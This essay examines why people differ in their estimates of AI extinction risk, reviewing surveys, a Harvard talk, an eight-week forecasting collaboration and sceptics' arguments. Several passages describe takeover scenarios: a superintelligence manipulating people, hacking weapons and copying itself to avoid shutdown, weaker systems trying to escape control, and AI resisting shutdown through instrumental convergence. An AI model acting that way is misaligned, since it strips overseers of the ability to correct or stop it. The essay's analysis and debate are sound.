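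Researchers have studied the question more thoroughly for climate change. *What we think others think and do about climate change* (2025) surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries and found that people in every country underestimated how common pro-climate views were, by at least 7.5%. *Misperceptions of climate attitudes among farmers and the general public* surveyed 467 farmers and 1,200 other people in Ireland and found that every group underestimated the public's worry, but the more worried people were themselves, the more worried they thought others were. If AI is similar, calm people will find it easier than alarmed people do to believe that everyone else is calm.

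Some of this underestimation may have nothing to do with other people's behaviour. A person with no idea how many Americans are concerned about AI threatening human survival might guess 50%, when Quinnipiac found 73%. People who guess near the middle would also overestimate how common rare views are. *Rethinking pluralistic ignorance* does find errors in both directions when people estimate how much others do about the climate.

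A pollster could cheaply test whether people misjudge each other's concern about extinction from AI by asking them how concerned they are and what percentage of the country they think would give the same answer. If people turned out to be wrong, telling them the true figure might not change much. In the 11-country climate study, participants who learned how many people shared their views became slightly more willing to express them, but were hardly any more likely to act.

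## Missing information, honest disagreement or bias

Someone may be calm about AI extinction without being biased, either because she has never heard the argument for the danger or because she knows it well and thinks it fails. Researchers have tested both possibilities in studies of people's views on AI, though with small and unusual samples. They have rarely done this for the psychological explanations.

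### What AI researchers know about the argument

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who work on AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading AI conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

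Participants rated how well they knew eight technical ideas. For instrumental convergence, a central step in the argument for AI takeover, 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it, while 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The abstract says only 21% had heard of it, which doesn't match these figures.) But 41% knew as little about Markov random fields, a long-established statistical tool, so some of this ignorance may reflect how specialised AI research is. People can also know an idea without knowing its name, and about half of the participants agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control.

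People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks from AI are "generally overstated", but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity would account for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The ten or so safety researchers may have produced much of this correlation. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. They may have learned the terms because they were already worried enough to go into safety research.

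Field found a larger difference for familiarity with scalable oversight, which means methods of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of the participants who knew the idea at least fairly well, 15% thought we could always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. However, the most concerned participants knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

Field then tested whether information changes minds by randomly giving each participant one of four short texts. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook; Bill Joy, a computer scientist; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a Wired article that didn't mention extinction. Participants became slightly more concerned on average, but this could have been chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text. With groups that small,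 a simple comparison of two texts could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.85 standard deviations (√(16 ÷ 22) ≈ 0.85), which would be a large effect for five minutes of reading.

Some readers understood the text and disagreed with it. One objected that extending the historical trend in computer chips far enough would require transistors smaller than physics allows. More familiarity with safety terms would not answer that objection. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement, but the survey supports this only weakly, and the experiment was too small to settle it.

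Information that responds to a person's own doubts might work better than a standard text. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which people who believed in conspiracy theories discussed the evidence with a chatbot. Their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. Many psychologists had assumed that such people wanted to believe and would ignore the facts. Someone who seems to be in denial about AI may similarly have a few specific doubts that nobody has answered.

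### A talk at Harvard

Evidence from a public event in March 2026 further supports the idea that calm people lack information. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after Soares presented the case from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had gathered from colleagues.

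About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the argument before.

| Earlier familiarity with the argument | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
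|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The people who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most, as one would expect if the argument persuades people who hear it. But all the groups had similar estimates before the talk, so a lack of information hadn't kept the newcomers calm. By the end of the evening, people who had known less tended to be more worried than people who had known more, the reverse of the pattern in Field's survey.

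The experts' results deserve little weight, because two people who lowered their estimates account for the whole downward shift. Even if each of the ten experts had the same 22% chance of raising their estimate as people who knew a great deal, there would be about an 8% chance that none of them did (0.78¹⁰ ≈ 0.08). The experts had also probably heard most of what Soares said before, so they had less reason to change their minds.

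The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before it started, 93% agreed with the CAIS statement on extinction, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Some may have raised their estimates because the event made higher ones seem expected, although the survey was anonymous. Soares wrote the study with Kestin and has an interest in showing that his own talk works.

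Even if the talk persuaded people, that doesn't show they had been missing the truth. An equally good speaker on the other side might have moved the same newcomers down by 12 points. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning newcomers to hear Soares, a sceptic or both, and surveying them again a month later.

### Eight weeks of argument

If people are calm about AI extinction only because they lack information, studying the argument for long enough should make them worried. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The concerned participants were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded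 the project, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Between the start and the end, the median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants.

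Measured in odds, the two groups moved by similar amounts, although the concerned group's five-point fall looks much larger than the sceptics' rise. The concerned group's odds fell from 1:3 to 1:4, a factor of about 1.3, and the sceptics' odds rose by a factor of about 1.2, so neither group was clearly more stubborn. The participants also didn't credit all of this movement to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI after GPT-4 came out.

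The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that sceptics in an earlier forecasting tournament hadn't had enough time to absorb the argument. That explanation fits the sceptics in this project poorly, because they could summarise the other side's case well. It is also not unusual for opponents to finish such a project still disagreeing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars asked about their own joint projects with opponents, about 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

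#### How careful people can stay far apart

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. If two perfectly rational people start with the same probabilities, and their current estimates are common knowledge between them, those estimates must be equal. In practice, people start with different probabilities, so they can disagree for years without being irrational.

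The two groups did start from different assumptions. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics tended to assume the world changes slowly, which would make a sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned group pointed out that when a more intelligent species such as humans arrives, less intelligent ones often die out. The sceptics also put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

Small disagreements about each step can add up to a large disagreement about the risk of extinction. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median estimates of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They disagreed about how soon AI would be far more capable than people in every relevant area, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

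If we treat these as four steps that must all go badly, and assume that each person gives every step the same probability once the earlier ones have happened, a concerned participant who ends at 20% would give each step about 69% (0.88 × 0.69⁴ ≈ 0.20). A sceptic who ends at 0.12% would give each about 19% (0.90 × 0.19⁴ ≈ 0.0012). Their final estimates differ by a factor of about 170, but their answers at each step differ by a factor of less than four. On a question such as how well society would respond, both 19% and 69% seem defensible.

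The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being shut down. Yet they expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The break-ins of summer 2026 were a different kind of event, since an AI agent can attack a company without having any of these abilities. It would still be worth asking the same 22 people for their estimates again.

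Many of the sceptics still took the risks of AI seriously. The median sceptic saw a 30% chance of a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a population collapse or widespread misery, compared with 40% in the concerned group. The median sceptic expected that in 2450 AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. One sceptic said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of a mass catastrophe as they would to a 25% chance.

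Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants who strongly disagreed, so their project can't measure how common well-informed scepticism is. It also can't rule out bias, since someone can spend 80 hours defending what she wanted to believe. But it shows that some people know the argument well and still find it weak.

### Where the two sides part ways

*Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, analysed what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast from 2018 to 2026. It used language models to divide each guest's reasoning into definitions, facts, forecasts, claims about causes, and values. For extinction risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments, each pairing an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one, and found that 82% reached incompatible conclusions.

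The models then looked for the disagreements that produced the others. On average, 40.1% of these were about cause and effect, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and only 11.1% about values. Most of these speakers apparently agree that extinction would be terrible but disagree about whether AI would cause it.

The disagreement between Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy is a clear example. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, and thinks people will have AI assistants that protect them from hostile AI as spam filters block unwanted email. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each new danger, as they have in the past, while Yampolskiy answers that nobody gets a second chance after extinction. They disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure,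 so a fact about today's AI would not settle the dispute.

Optimists tended to see AI as something people design, while pessimists tended to see it as something whose abilities and failures emerge in ways nobody foresees. Field found much the same division, with one cluster of participants seeing AI as a controllable tool and another as an uncontrollable agent. The two studies used different people and methods, which makes it more likely that the division is real.

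Neither study shows why people took the side they did. Fridman chooses his guests, and language models can misread an argument, although two people checked the results for 30 speakers. More importantly, people on both sides may have found their reasons after reaching their conclusions. According to Kunda, someone who wants AI to be safe will look for a respectable argument that it is, and so might give exactly the same reasons as LeCun.

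### The sceptics' arguments and the replies

We can judge an argument without knowing why someone accepts it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* sets out three arguments that often appear in the media and finds problems with each. One of the lead author's six co-authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the danger, so a sceptic might have defended the arguments more vigorously.

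The argument most directly about the probability of extinction is that people would have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that if a doomsday computer would be dangerous, we should not build one. Others argue that an AI system would have reason to keep us alive because, until machines ran the whole economy, it would need people to supply its electricity and chips. People could refuse to automate everything, keep AI away from weapons, or switch it off.

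*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* replies that these opportunities would be little use once a superintelligence existed, because it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, hack into weapons systems and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to switch it off. The best opportunity would come earlier, but developers might not recognise it, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly. They might also be unwilling to stop. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

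This reply is strong if AI goes quickly from harmless to far more capable than people. If it improves gradually, we should expect weaker systems to try to escape control and fail, which would warn people while they could still act. The refusal to pause in 2023 is also weaker evidence now that several heads of AI companies have called for slower development. The argument depends largely on how fast AI progresses and whether companies can cooperate, and reasonable people disagree about both.

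Others argue that AI can endanger humanity only if people are careless, greedy or malicious, so we should work on those failings and put few resources into takeover scenarios. One reply is that researchers working separately could each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If "human failings" covers that too, it covers every possible mistake, including a failure to study how an AI takeover might happen, so the argument gives no reason to neglect that work.

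The third argument is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and helps AI companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* finds little evidence of this. California's governor, for example, signed laws against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. Hoes and Gilardi also found no consistent sign of distraction among individual readers. In any case, a warning can be both distracting and true, so this argument, like the one about human failings, gives no reason to think extinction unlikely.

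LeCun's argument that progress will be gradual is a better reason for a low estimate, and so is the claim that AI would lack dangerous drives because people design it. The usual answer to the second is instrumental convergence, which could lead an AI system to resist shutdown even if nobody designed it to. People still disagree about whether real systems would do this consistently enough to threaten everyone.

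### Turning the psychology on the alarmed

Sceptics also have psychological explanations for why others worry. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng asks why well-informed people fear dangers he considers unrealistic. He thinks that some companies use fear to persuade governments to restrict their competitors, and that some founders use it to impress investors, because a technology powerful enough to destroy the world sounds valuable. Warnings also attract attention. Ng says he has seen people make mild statements about the danger, receive praise and become more extreme. They may then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said in public.

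The investor Marc Andreessen made a similar charge in a 2023 essay. He borrowed the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from accounts of Prohibition, which benefited both sincere Christians and criminal alcohol sellers. In his view, some people who call for AI regulation sincerely believe in the danger, while others stand to profit from the rules. He counted people who are paid to warn about AI among the bootleggers.

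The companies do have these incentives, but their behaviour only partly fits the charge. Some of the largest lobbied in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reports that whistleblowers accused OpenAI in 2024 of using restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks to regulators. A company that profited from every kind of alarm would have no reason to suppress such reports. But a company might still welcome vague talk about future superintelligence while suppressing complaints about its current products. Andreessen has interests too, since his firm invests in AI and helped fund a campaign against strict regulation.

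Selection probably explains the alarm of people who work on AI safety better than greed does, since people who doubt the danger seldom join groups such as MIRI. The concerned participants in the forecasting project joined through personal recommendations, and Soares's audience chose to hear him. None of these groups is a random sample of people who have studied the argument.

Once people join such a group, its members can influence what they believe. Rosenberg and colleagues found that both sceptics and concerned participants would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds by 2030. The researchers think the more likely reason is that people trust their peers to notice important evidence, although people may also want to fit in. A safety researcher who lowers her estimate of the risk from 50% to 5% could lose friends, funding and her reputation for seeing the danger early,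 and an engineer who raises his from 1% to 50% could lose just as much among colleagues who think the danger is nonsense.

Some concerned forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk because political interest in AI grew in 2023. This is modest evidence against the charge that group loyalty keeps alarmed people from accepting good news, though these forecasters may have been less attached to the idea that AI is dangerous than people who campaign about it. A better test would be to ask people at an AI safety conference for their estimates, half of them anonymously and half in front of their colleagues, and then do the same at a conference of AI engineers. If peer pressure matters, the public estimates should be higher than the anonymous ones at the safety conference and lower at the engineering conference.

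Ng doesn't rely on his own explanation. He says that people's motives are hard to guess and that arguments about substance should matter most. Yudkowsky gave his readers nearly the same advice in 2008, although he and Ng disagree almost completely about the danger of AI.

### What a debunking argument can and cannot do

A debunking argument can remove a reason for a belief, but it doesn't provide a reason for the opposite belief. Suppose a woman puts the risk of AI extinction at 5%, then raises her estimate to 17% because an eminent researcher sounds frightened. She later learns that he would have sounded frightened whatever the facts, because his funding depends on it. She should go back to 5%, but not down to 1%, because his warning gives her no evidence either way.

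The same is true of reassurance. If she had lowered her estimate from 5% to 1% because an AI executive sounded calm, and then learned that he was protecting his company's share price, she should return to 5% and no higher. Showing that the probability is really 1% or 50% requires an argument about AI itself.

How much a researcher's possible bias should matter to a reader depends on what she is relying on. If he gave her an argument she can check herself, his funding makes no difference, just as a mathematician's salary doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. But most people can't check claims about how AI systems develop goals, so they have to take somebody's word for them. They have good reason to ask whether that person would have said the same thing if the facts had been different.

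A possible motive is weak evidence that someone is unreliable, because almost everyone who talks about AI has one. Stronger evidence would be a private estimate that differs from the public one, a change of mind just after taking a new job, or a habit of questioning only unwelcome evidence. A statement deserves more trust when making it goes against the speaker's own interests. This applies to Kokotajlo, who expected to lose his shares in exchange for the freedom to criticise OpenAI, and would also apply to a safety researcher who gave up her funding to announce that the danger was small.

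The woman also has to apply the same standard to both sides. If she ignores everyone who owns AI shares and everyone who earns a living from AI safety, she will have few experts left and must rely more on her own judgement, which may also be biased. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely that at least one of them must be badly wrong, but waiting to see whether humanity survives won't help her much in working out which. If Hinton puts the risk of extinction at 15%, LeCun puts it at 1% and humanity survives, that outcome is only about 1.2 times as likely on LeCun's estimate as on Hinton's (0.99 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.2).

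### What each explanation predicts

The explanations for calm and alarm make different predictions, but researchers have tested only some of these predictions on people's attitudes to AI. Several explanations can also be true of the same person, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What researchers have observed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Calm people know less about the argument and become worried when they learn it | Field found a weak link with knowledge and no clear effect of reading. Newcomers in Kestin and Soares became more worried, but had not been calmer to begin with |
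| Honest disagreement | People who understand each other's arguments still give different estimates, and can say where they differ | Rosenberg and colleagues observed both. *Why They Disagree* traced most disputes to causes and forecasts |
| Difficulty in feeling the danger | Vivid examples make people more worried | Headlines about catastrophe slightly raised people's ratings of the danger. Nobody appears to have tested personal stories about extinction |
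| Motivated reasoning | People who hope AI is safe discount alarming evidence more than others with the same information | Experiments on politics and health support this. No published experiment appears to test it on AI extinction |
| Financial and political incentives | People's estimates fall when they gain a stake in AI and rise when they give it up | People with large stakes are on both sides. Nobody appears to have followed the same people over time |
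| Fear of death | Warnings about extinction remind people of their own death, and they dismiss the warnings | Large studies failed to reproduce the theory's main effect. The prediction about AI is untested |
| Other people's calm | People underestimate how worried others are, and speak up once others do | More than 1,100 AI workers signed a joint letter on its first day. Nobody appears to have measured whether people misjudge others' fear of extinction |
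| Attention, status and loyalty among the alarmed | Alarmed people resist good news and sound more worried in public than in private | Some concerned forecasters lowered their estimates after good news. Nobody appears to have compared their public and private estimates |
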